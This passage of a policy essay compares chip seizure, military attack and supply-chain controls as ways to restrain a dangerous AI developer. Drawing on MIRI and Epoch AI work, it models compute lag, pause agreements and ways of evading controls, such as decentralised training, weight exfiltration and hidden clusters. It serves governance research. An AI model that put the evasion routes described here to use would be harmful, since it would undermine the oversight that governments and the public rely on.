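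If governments later decided that they had exaggerated the danger, they could lift an export ban in a day, but they might need a decade to rebuild a company like TSMC. Krueger wants reversal to be that hard, because a halt that governments could easily reverse might not survive the next election or trade dispute. The plan makes sense only if all advanced AI development is too dangerous to continue. A government worried about one reckless company would have to cut off everyone's supply of new chips, and would still have to deal with the chips that company already owned.

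## Why is software harder to take away than hardware?

A developer that lost every chip would still have its models' weights, the code that trained them, and staff who know how to train such models again.

### Chips, weights, code and know-how

| | Chips | Model weights | Code | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs an advanced fab | Takes hours | Takes seconds | Happens whenever people talk, publish or change jobs |
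| Hiding | Hard above about 10,000 chips, because of power and cooling | Fit on a portable drive | Fits on a memory stick | Is in people's heads |
| Wear | Several per cent may fail each year | None | None, though new chips may need new code | Fades if a team breaks up |
| Replacement | Months or years if suppliers refuse | Immediate from a backup, otherwise a new training run | Immediate from a backup | New staff have to learn it, with help from published research |
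| Proof of removal | Inspectors can count chips and watch someone destroy them | No known method | No known method | Impossible |

The weights of the leading open models take up about 1 terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. An office with a one-gigabit internet connection could send that much data abroad in a little over two hours.

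Software loses some of its value with time. A model that finds security flaws becomes less dangerous once other people have used similar models to fix those flaws. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon this year could probably still do so in 2030.

### Proving that a model is gone

Regulators can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete models it had built with its users' pictures, and required a sworn statement as proof. A sworn statement may be enough from a small company that fears prosecution, but it wouldn't reassure China about an American developer or the United States about a Chinese one.

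Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A large training run keeps copies of the weights on many chips and regularly saves the unfinished model. Even if tamper-proof logs accounted for every copy, someone could work out the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. So even a developer that had deleted everything would have no way to prove it.

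Inspectors could do more if they arrived before training began. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes a device that would tap every cable into and out of a data centre and send a digital fingerprint of the traffic elsewhere. Auditors wouldn't see the data, but they could ask the owner to send it again and check that the fingerprints matched. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out of the building, and no device can detect a copy that left before it was installed.

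### Trained on 100,000 chips, run on a few

Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, because training involves far more text. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 operations to train and uses 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) at a time, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Writing one token, or word fragment, takes roughly two operations for each of those parameters. Training the model therefore took as much computing as writing about 54 trillion tokens, or 54 billion answers of a thousand tokens each.

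Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them can hold a 1-terabyte model, and 16 leave some memory for the computation. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Larger models need a few more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) described Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as by far the largest open-weight model in July. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would take 18 H100s.

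A government that wants to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model has to watch large clusters, but once the model exists, containing it requires watching almost every group of chips that could run it. Barnett thinks containment might be prohibitively difficult. Hardware would still limit what someone with a small group of chips could do, since 16 chips can't run thousands of copies at once or let one copy work on a problem at enormous length.

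### How quickly training gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Better training data has much the same effect, and most estimates of the yearly reduction count both. Barnett cites estimates, made using several methods, that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

One method is to pick a level of ability, plot each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fit a line to measure how fast the compute needed falls. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) does this for models released between 2023 and 2025.

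Another method is to fit an equation that relates ability to training compute and release date. Anson Ho and others did this in 2024 with models from 2012 to 2023, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a statistical model in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first combined many tests into a single scale.

Experiments offer a more direct comparison. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained older and newer designs at several sizes to measure how much compute each improvement saved. Gundlach later made a narrower estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holding the data and model size fixed. The table also includes the judgement from Epoch AI's review of most of this work, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

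| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | Not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to 10^23 operations | 2.2-fold | Not given |
| Ho and others, 2024 | Equation, initial training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Equation | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Equation | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across families of models |
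| Epoch AI | Judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Lines on a graph | 16-fold (median) or about 60-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how soon other developers can match an existing model with less compute. This catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, because those developers know the result is possible and can learn from the stronger model's output. Scher's estimate also counts improvements made after the initial training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out.

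The data is also poor. Companies seldom publish how much compute they used, so each of Scher's lines is based on only a handful of models. The results for individual levels of ability ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the comments argued that newer models may be better tuned to the tests, which would exaggerate progress. The equations can also assume that all companies have equally good software on any given date, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this may have made one of its growth rates as much as nine times too high.

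A deeper problem is that the savings in these experiments depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that save more compute as training runs grow. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure assumes that the pattern continues over a further 100,000-fold increase in size.

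### The shrinking cap

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year. After three years, developers would need only about 3.7×10^22 operations (10^24 ÷ 3³) to train a model that used to need 10^24. The cap would have to fall to that level to hold capability constant.

The table shows the same calculation at other rates. The last column gives the time 16 H100s, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would take to train up to the lowered cap. They would need five years to reach the original cap.

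| Yearly progress | Cap after one year | Cap after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach the three-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 6.3×10^23 | 2.4×10^23 | 15 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3×10^23 | 3.7×10^22 | 10 weeks |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 10^21 | 2 days |
| 60-fold | 1.7×10^22 | 4.6×10^18 | 12 minutes |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a three-year forecast. Catch-up depends partly on having stronger models to learn from, and a worldwide cap would stop anyone from training them. The lower rates are therefore a better guide for an international halt. Scher's higher estimates are more relevant to a single restricted developer, because its competitors keep advancing and it can learn from them.

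Falling hardware prices add to the effect of algorithmic progress. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with 3-fold annual algorithmic progress, that cuts the cost of training a given model almost fourfold each year.

At some point, training runs become too small to police. *Is a pause enforceable*, which introduces a 2026 paper on catching illicit chips, suggests that every policy might have such a "breakdown point". A few hundred chips can escape notice almost anywhere, and 300 H100s could already perform more than 10^24 operations in about three months. Barnett expects compute limits to become infeasible if progress continues until one consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

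### Training across many small sites

A developer might also get round a limit on large clusters by linking small ones. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, which spreads a run over several clusters, from decentralised training, which uses machines contributed by a community. They warn that both could make training harder to detect and shut down.

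Two training runs in 2026 show the extent of this progress. The operation counts in the table use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | Contributors with eight Nvidia B200s each |

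*Agora* (2026) describes the 40-day Pluralis-8B run. Contributors came and went throughout, and each held only one part of the model, so no one had the complete weights. A government trying to stop such a run would have no single data centre to raid.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports results competitive with models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. Contributors compressed their updates more than 146-fold and sent them infrequently over standard internet links. The run used about half the compute at which MIRI's draft would ban training outright. Each contributor's eight chips were equivalent to roughly 20 H100s, slightly more than the draft would allow without monitoring.

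Much larger runs may also be possible. Simulations summarised by MIRI suggest that small groups of chips, costing less than $4 billion in total, could together perform 10^26 operations. At $500,000 for a group of 16 H100s, $4 billion would buy 8,000 groups. A rich state could afford this, but it would have to hide thousands of sites and keep their staff from talking.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting and limits on each cluster's memory as well as its speed. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a competent developer might disguise it. Governments could also lower the size at which monitoring begins, but would then have to inspect more people.

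### Learning from stronger models

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings are larger for narrow skills such as mathematics. Distillation takes little data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling its Claude models, may have collected 100 billion.

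A small model can't learn everything a larger one can do. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. In April 2026 a White House memorandum said that models distilled without permission could look comparable on selected tests without matching the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

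Distillation mostly helps a developer catch up, so it is less useful to one that is already ahead. The owner of the stronger model can also refuse to serve a suspicious customer, unless the model's weights are public.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that the time open models take to match the first closed model of a generation has halved with each generation.

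This limits what a government can achieve by restricting one developer. A cut in compute might set back the developer's own training by two years, but the developer could still download a model four months behind the frontier and run it on its remaining chips. The lag could grow again if companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered on open ones.

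### Does research need chips too?

The best counterargument is that researchers need compute to find better methods, so a developer that loses its chips may also lose much of its ability to make up for the loss.

There is good evidence that developing new methods takes a lot of compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which have far less compute than the American leaders, still spend much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't just scale them up from small versions. If the value of new methods also depends on large training runs, a compute cap would reduce the benefit of methods developers already have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a model in which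 algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. In that model, capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing.

But the same paper points out that a long shortage could push researchers towards methods that suit small runs. Academics already do some of this because they can't afford large runs. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

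*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how AI agreements might work, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. By the same rule, a developer that lost three-quarters of its research compute would work at half speed, and one that lost 90% would still work at about a third of its original speed. However, nobody has measured what happens to a leading developer after such a cut.

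AI systems that do research themselves could weaken the reply. They still need chips, but a developer could use better methods to get more research from the ones it has. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research effort does two things:

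- It at least doubles the research AI can do with each unit of compute. The central estimate is a 2.1-fold gain, barely enough.
- It at least doubles the limit set by tasks that only humans can do. The central estimate is an 11-fold gain.

Tadepalli then varied the inputs across the range supported by published evidence, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. This figure is not a forecast, because it depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency progress. Acceleration never continued when that rate was in the slowest fifth of its range, but it continued in 85% of simulations when the rate was in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, the activities a restriction would hurt most.

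According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, millions of virtual researchers may also be held back by how well they can divide up their work and combine the results. In its February review, Epoch AI leaned towards thinking a runaway acceleration unlikely, but still gave a roughly 15% chance that automated research would lead to a 100,000-fold software gain in a year.

A deep cut to all of a developer's compute would probably slow its research as well as its training, unlike a cap that leaves small experiments alone. The historical rates of software progress come from years when compute was growing fast, so they probably overstate what a developer could achieve under tight limits. They still suggest that limits on hardware alone would weaken every year.

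### What restricting software would require

Governments would have to secure the weights of dangerous models, limit what researchers publish and limit some research itself.

Securing the weights is the least controversial of these. For example, a data centre can limit the speed of its outgoing traffic. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to send out 1 terabyte, though compressing the weights would shorten that. But such measures protect a developer from thieves. If the developer is the danger, somebody else has to take control of the data centre before the developer makes a private copy of the weights.

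Limits on publication have a mixed history. *Restricting dangerous research* looks for lessons in past restrictions on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research. The United States treated strong encryption software as a munition for much of the 1990s, but the free program PGP spread around the world anyway, and the government dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Nuclear secrecy has been more useful, partly because a bomb also needs uranium or plutonium. This suggests that secrecy about AI methods would work best alongside control of chips. Barnett notes that leading AI companies still publish research on efficient distributed training.

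Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. Officials could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. This group may be small. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the compute to build a leading model, according to *Article IX*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It. A government would find it hard to recruit many of them into a secret project unnoticed.

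Researchers could still move to a country that refused to cooperate, and governments would be reluctant to open classified programmes to inspectors. Interviews would also be much less useful once AI systems could do the research. MIRI summarises a study of nearly 30 ways to verify research limits, including international search warrants and automated reviews of training code that alert a person only when something looks wrong. MIRI considers whistleblower protection the easiest place to start because it needs no new technology.

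All of this would restrict speech and scientific work far more directly than limiting chips does. Officials would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to discuss, and a useful medical method might also make a general-purpose model more capable. Researchers might be unable to criticise a decision without revealing what it was about.

### Which losses of control are reversible?

Barnett ranks 15 ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI, by how hard each would be to reverse.

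| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Losing track of existing chips | Developers defeating the monitoring of chips |
| New, more efficient kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Losing track of new chip production | Growing influence of AI companies |
| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Advances in distributed training | States refusing international verification |
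| Release of such a model | Failure of research restrictions | Weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Release of AI that can operate and copy itself without people | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it | |
| | Geopolitical changes | |

Everything in the first column is mainly about software. The ranking is Barnett's own judgement, and MIRI favours a halt, but most of it fits the evidence on copying and deletion. Distributed training looks misplaced in the second column, because nobody can withdraw a published method for it. Barnett may have put it there because governments can respond to it by tracking chips.

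Barnett also warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. He therefore recommends acting early, starting with measures that would make a later halt possible without committing anyone to it. These include tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

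## How do the three options compare, and which suits which developer?

An attack does most of its damage on the first day, while a supply cut takes about a year to have much effect. So which one holds a developer back more depends on how fast compute is growing and how long the delay has to last.

### One example, worked through

Suppose a developer's installed compute doubles every nine months, close to the recent global rate. This example ignores chips wearing out, but that makes little difference over three years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that companies were still training frontier models on a typical leading chip 3.9 years after its release.

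Set the developer's compute today at 1. After t months it would normally have K = 2^(t/9). If a restriction leaves it with a smaller amount, A, then its compute lag in months is:

lag = 9 × log₂(K ÷ A)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two amounts, and each doubling is worth nine months.

| Restriction | Compute left (A) | Lag at once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
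|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% once, new chips arrive as planned | K − 0.9 | 30 months | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Cut new chips by 90%, leave existing ones | 0.9 + 0.1K | 0 | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Perfect cap at today's level | 1 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Cap at today's level, but a tenth of the planned new chips leak through | 0.9 + 0.1K | 0 | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Destroy 90% and cut new chips by 90% | 0.1K | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

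The first row can be checked at one year, when K is 2^(12/9), or 2.52. The attack destroyed 0.9, so the developer has 1.62. Dividing 2.52 by 1.62 gives 1.56, which is 0.64 of a doubling, or about six months.

After exactly one doubling, or nine months, the attack and the supply cut each leave the developer about eight months behind. From then on, the supply cut sets it back more. The timing is the same whatever the percentage, as long as the attack destroys the same share of existing chips as the cut removes from new ones.

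Leaks limit the lag a supply cut can cause, however long the cut lasts. The lag can't exceed 30 months if a tenth of the planned chips get through, 16 months if three-tenths do, or nine months if half do.

In the first year, the attack removes 55% of the total computing the developer could do, and the supply cut removes 35%. Over three years, the attack removes 17% and the supply cut 73%. An attack is therefore the stronger measure against a particular training run next spring, but much weaker against the developer's progress over several years.

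If the developer rents its chips, a government can get the result in the bottom row without destroying anything, by ordering cloud companies to withdraw 90% of the chips and supply only a tenth of the planned growth. The developer would stay 30 months behind as long as the order held and it found no other supplier.

These results depend on a few assumptions. The first row applies only if the developer has somewhere to put its new chips. If the attack also wrecked the buildings, so that the developer could install nothing for a year and the chips went to other customers, the lag would be 42 months after one year, six months after two years and two months after three years.

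The growth rate of a developer's compute matters even more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year. If a developer's compute quadrupled every year, destroying 90% of it would cause a lag of 20 months at first but only two months a year later. Some evidence suggests that growth in world compute capacity is slowing, though Epoch AI says this evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If the developer's compute instead doubled every 18 months, the same attack would leave it 22 months behind after one year and 11 months behind after two years. A slowdown in the chip industry would therefore make one-off destruction more effective than it is now.

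### Why a lag in compute is not a lag in capability

A developer whose compute is 30 months behind may have models that are only a few months behind. China is the best real example. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, which by the formula above puts China 26 months behind. The gap between the countries' best models looks much smaller, whichever measure one uses. (Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the leading open-weight models are Chinese.)

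| Source | Estimated gap | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnects | 3–5 months | Overall performance after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | General capability index, average since January 2026 |
| Epoch AI's *Data Insights* | 6–7 months | Cybersecurity |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months | Tests whose questions are public |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months | Tests whose questions are private |

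The comparison is rough, because much of the compute in both countries is used for work unrelated to building leading models. But there are good reasons to expect the gap in capability to be smaller than the gap in compute. A developer that is short of chips can move them from serving customers to research. Losing compute also slows research less than proportionally, and better methods keep reducing the compute a given model needs. Most importantly, a developer that is behind can learn from whoever is ahead.

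*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies that last effect. In its main example, a follower starts six months behind a leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and methods. If the leader paused, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity, which stands in for limits on hardware, would add 1.3 months, while halving the flow of ideas from the leader would add 2.9 months. The 81% is the value that makes the model match the assumed lead and catch-up time, not a measurement. If the true share is lower, hardware limits matter more.

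China's experience is also a poor guide to what would happen to the leading developer, which has nobody to copy. The same loss of chips would probably reduce its capability more, at least until it could learn from a competitor that had overtaken it.

### The options against the five tests

The table lists lawful seizure separately from military or cyber attack because they differ so much, though both are one-off interventions. The lags come from the example above and assume limits of 90%.

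| | Continuing control | Lawful seizure | Attack | Supply-chain control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time bought (compute lag) | 30 months while it holds, if it covers chips already in use | 30 months at first, 6 after a year if the developer can buy or rent again | The same, or more if rebuilding is slow | 10 months after one year, 24 after three |
| Cost of keeping it up | High: inspectors, investigators and political will every year | Low, apart from lawsuits | Low for the attack itself, possibly enormous if the target retaliates | High: lost sales and constant bargaining with allies |
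| Ease of evasion | Fairly easy through shell companies, smuggling and foreign rental | Hard for the seized chips, easy to replace them without other controls | Hard for a large site, easier once the developer has dispersed or gone underground | Hard for some years, then easier as the target builds its own industry |
| Reversibility | Officials can lift it in a day | Good if the chips stay intact | None | Officials can lift a ban, but the target may never come back as a customer |
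| Harm to others | Checks and delays for honest customers, more surveillance | Other tenants may lose service | Deaths, lost services, possibly war | Shortages for other buyers, retaliation such as limits on rare earths |

Where a government can lawfully seize chips, an attack has almost no advantage over seizure. Seizure causes the same initial lag without killing anyone, and the government can return the chips if it was wrong. An attack can therefore be justified only where no court or friendly government can act.

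Continuing controls and supply-chain controls both impose recurring burdens, but on different people. An order against one developer mainly hurts that developer and its customers. A supply-chain control affects everyone who buys from the same factories, so it makes more sense against a whole country, or when the government doesn't know which developer to worry about.

### A developer at home

For an American developer, the best option is an order to its cloud suppliers, backed by the threat of seizure. The US government has jurisdiction, can demand records of every chip, and can act within days. A supply-chain control would add little, and it would deprive the developer's more careful competitors of new chips.

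The concentration of compute also helps here, because an order covering a handful of buildings can reach a great deal of it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months, slightly faster than the world total.

The government's reach weakens when the developer's chips are abroad. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that such sites operate under local law, and that the host government may be able to make a company disclose data or change its operations. The host may also gain leverage over American decisions, because moving a large data centre is expensive. Washington could still give orders to the American company,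 but the host government might tell it to keep the machines on. Brookings suggests deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries before the investments become too costly to reverse. A right to shut a site down would be an obvious condition to ask for at that stage, and would be very hard to get later.

### A developer that a rival state protects

To restrict a Chinese developer, the United States has to rely mainly on its control of the chip supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Supply-chain controls should therefore have a strong effect for at least a few years, despite some smuggling.

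Outsiders know a fair amount about individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, the site's cooling equipment, company disclosures and the availability of chips. China's total compute is much less certain. The top of ChinaTalk's plausible range is about three times the bottom, a difference equivalent to 14 months of compute lag. If the United States bombed several Chinese data centres, its officials might not know whether China was a year behind or roughly where they had believed it was before the attack.

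Timing is the main problem with supply-chain control. If intelligence suggested that a Chinese developer was three months from building something catastrophic, cutting off new chips would set its compute back by only about two and a half months by the end of those three months. The remaining choices would be persuasion and force. In the strike model, an attack would delay the developer by a few years at most, and the target would be a nuclear power. A government worried about this kind of developer should therefore restrict supply well before it has proof of danger, which means restricting some developers that turn out to be harmless. It should also use the time to negotiate limits that both countries can verify.

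### A hidden group

Rules that apply to every buyer, such as identity checks and a register of chip sales, offer the best chance of noticing a hidden group. Once the police have an address, a raid is the right tool.

A raid on such a group would have a more lasting effect than the worked example suggests, because the group wouldn't be doubling its compute every nine months. Suppose it had quietly collected 1,000 chips at a steady rate over two years, and a raid took 900 of them. If the group escaped arrest and kept collecting chips at the same rate, it would permanently stay about 22 months behind where it would have been without the raid. But the raid would do little to stop the group from using a stolen model if it had kept a copy and needed only a few chips to run it.

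### Why an agreement can run out of time

A negotiated pause looks like the gentlest way to restrain a state-backed developer, but *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that it becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. In its main example, a leader and a follower both stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. The argument goes like this:

1. The follower secretly restarts its research. The leader has to find out and restart its own before the follower reaches its level. The paper calls this time the response window.
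2. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months. That is twice the follower's original six-month lag, because the follower learns less and less from the leader as it gets closer.
3. During the pause, the follower accumulates chips that it could use to cheat. If it starts after a year, it catches up in 8.6 months. After two years, it needs only 5.7, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

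A formula gives the window for a follower that relies entirely on its own research. If it is L months behind, has κ times the leader's research capacity, and starts cheating d months into the pause, it catches up in:

T = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) × 2^(−d/12) ÷ κ)

The 12 appears because research capacity in the model doubles every 12 months, half as fast as compute does. A follower that has the leader's capacity but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause and 2.4 months a year later.

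The paper then models when both countries would want to comply. It gives each a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating successfully. A country caught within the window gets only the race payoff, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to keep the chance at 32%. Faster inspection costs more, and eventually both countries would rather race than pay for it. In the main example, this happens in month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months.

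| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same amount of safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | It can't start |

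Month 18.9 is not a reliable date to plan a treaty around. It depends partly on the values the paper gives to survival and strategic control, and the paper acknowledges that no evidence guides them. The paper also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the main example the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human scientists. The results change a good deal when the paper uses its own scenario's estimate that a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather lose its lead than race, so its threat to restart isn't credible, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

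The paper's argument that inspectors would have less time to detect cheating as the pause went on is more convincing than its dates. A rule that they must detect cheating within ten months would be good enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. With the current nine-month doubling time, the time available should shrink more slowly than in the paper, but it would still shrink.

The window shrinks because factories keep producing chips, so an agreement that capped chips as well as research would keep it open. Supply-chain control is therefore useful even between countries that have agreed to cooperate, and they have reason to negotiate about factories as well as training runs.

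### What has to be ready before a crisis

Some measures take years to prepare, and a government that waits for a crisis won't have them in time. It can't reconstruct records of who bought which chips after the chips have passed through resellers, or add off-switches to chips already in data centres. Agreements with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea take time, as do laws that let officials give orders to cloud companies. Security around model weights has to be in place before a dangerous model exists.

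Officials can often delay the restrictions themselves, because they can build the ability to withdraw chips without using it yet. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sensibly separate having this kind of ability from using it. They use the term "Off Switch" for the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world halt AI development on demand. They think an eventual halt is necessary, but argue that people who disagree should still want the ability, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats.

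Supply controls fall between these categories. They need to start early because they work slowly, but a public warning lets the developer stock up. In the worked example, a developer that bought an extra six months' worth of chips before a 90% supply cut would be five months behind after a year instead of ten. The benefit would shrink over time, and after three years the developer would be 21 months behind instead of 24. So officials should prepare early and impose the limit with as little notice as the law allows.

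Even a government that is prepared to attack does better to cut the chip supply first. If a supply cut is already in force when the attack destroys 90% of the developer's compute, the developer stays 30 months behind. If the government takes a year to arrange the cut afterwards, the developer has largely recovered by then, and two years after the attack it is only 15 months behind.

An attack could also undermine the controls meant to follow it. Suppose it angered foreign governments so much that half of the developer's planned new chips got through instead of a tenth. The table compares that outcome with a supply cut made without an attack, which keeps those governments' support.

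| | Lag at once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack destroys 90%, then half of new chips get through | 30 months | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| No attack, a tenth of new chips get through | 0 | 10 | 18 | 24 |

The attack is ahead for the first year but well behind after two years. The one-half figure is an assumption, but the mechanism is realistic because the United States depends on several other countries to control the chip supply. If those countries kept cooperating, or if the attack frightened them into stricter controls, the result would be much better for the attacker.

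Bombing data centres would also make inspections harder. Iran suspended its cooperation with nuclear inspectors after the 2025 strikes, and a country whose data centres had just been bombed would have a strong reason to hide the next ones. Barnett and Scher note that even a stand-off based on threats of sabotage needs security around AI projects that is tight enough to keep terrorists out but loose enough for rival states to see in and interfere. An attack would push the victim to tighten that security. They rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage and low under an agreed halt, and list how to move from the first to the second as an open research question. They suggest credible promises of non-aggression and sharing the benefits of AI as possible routes, but both would be much harder to offer to a country after bombing it.
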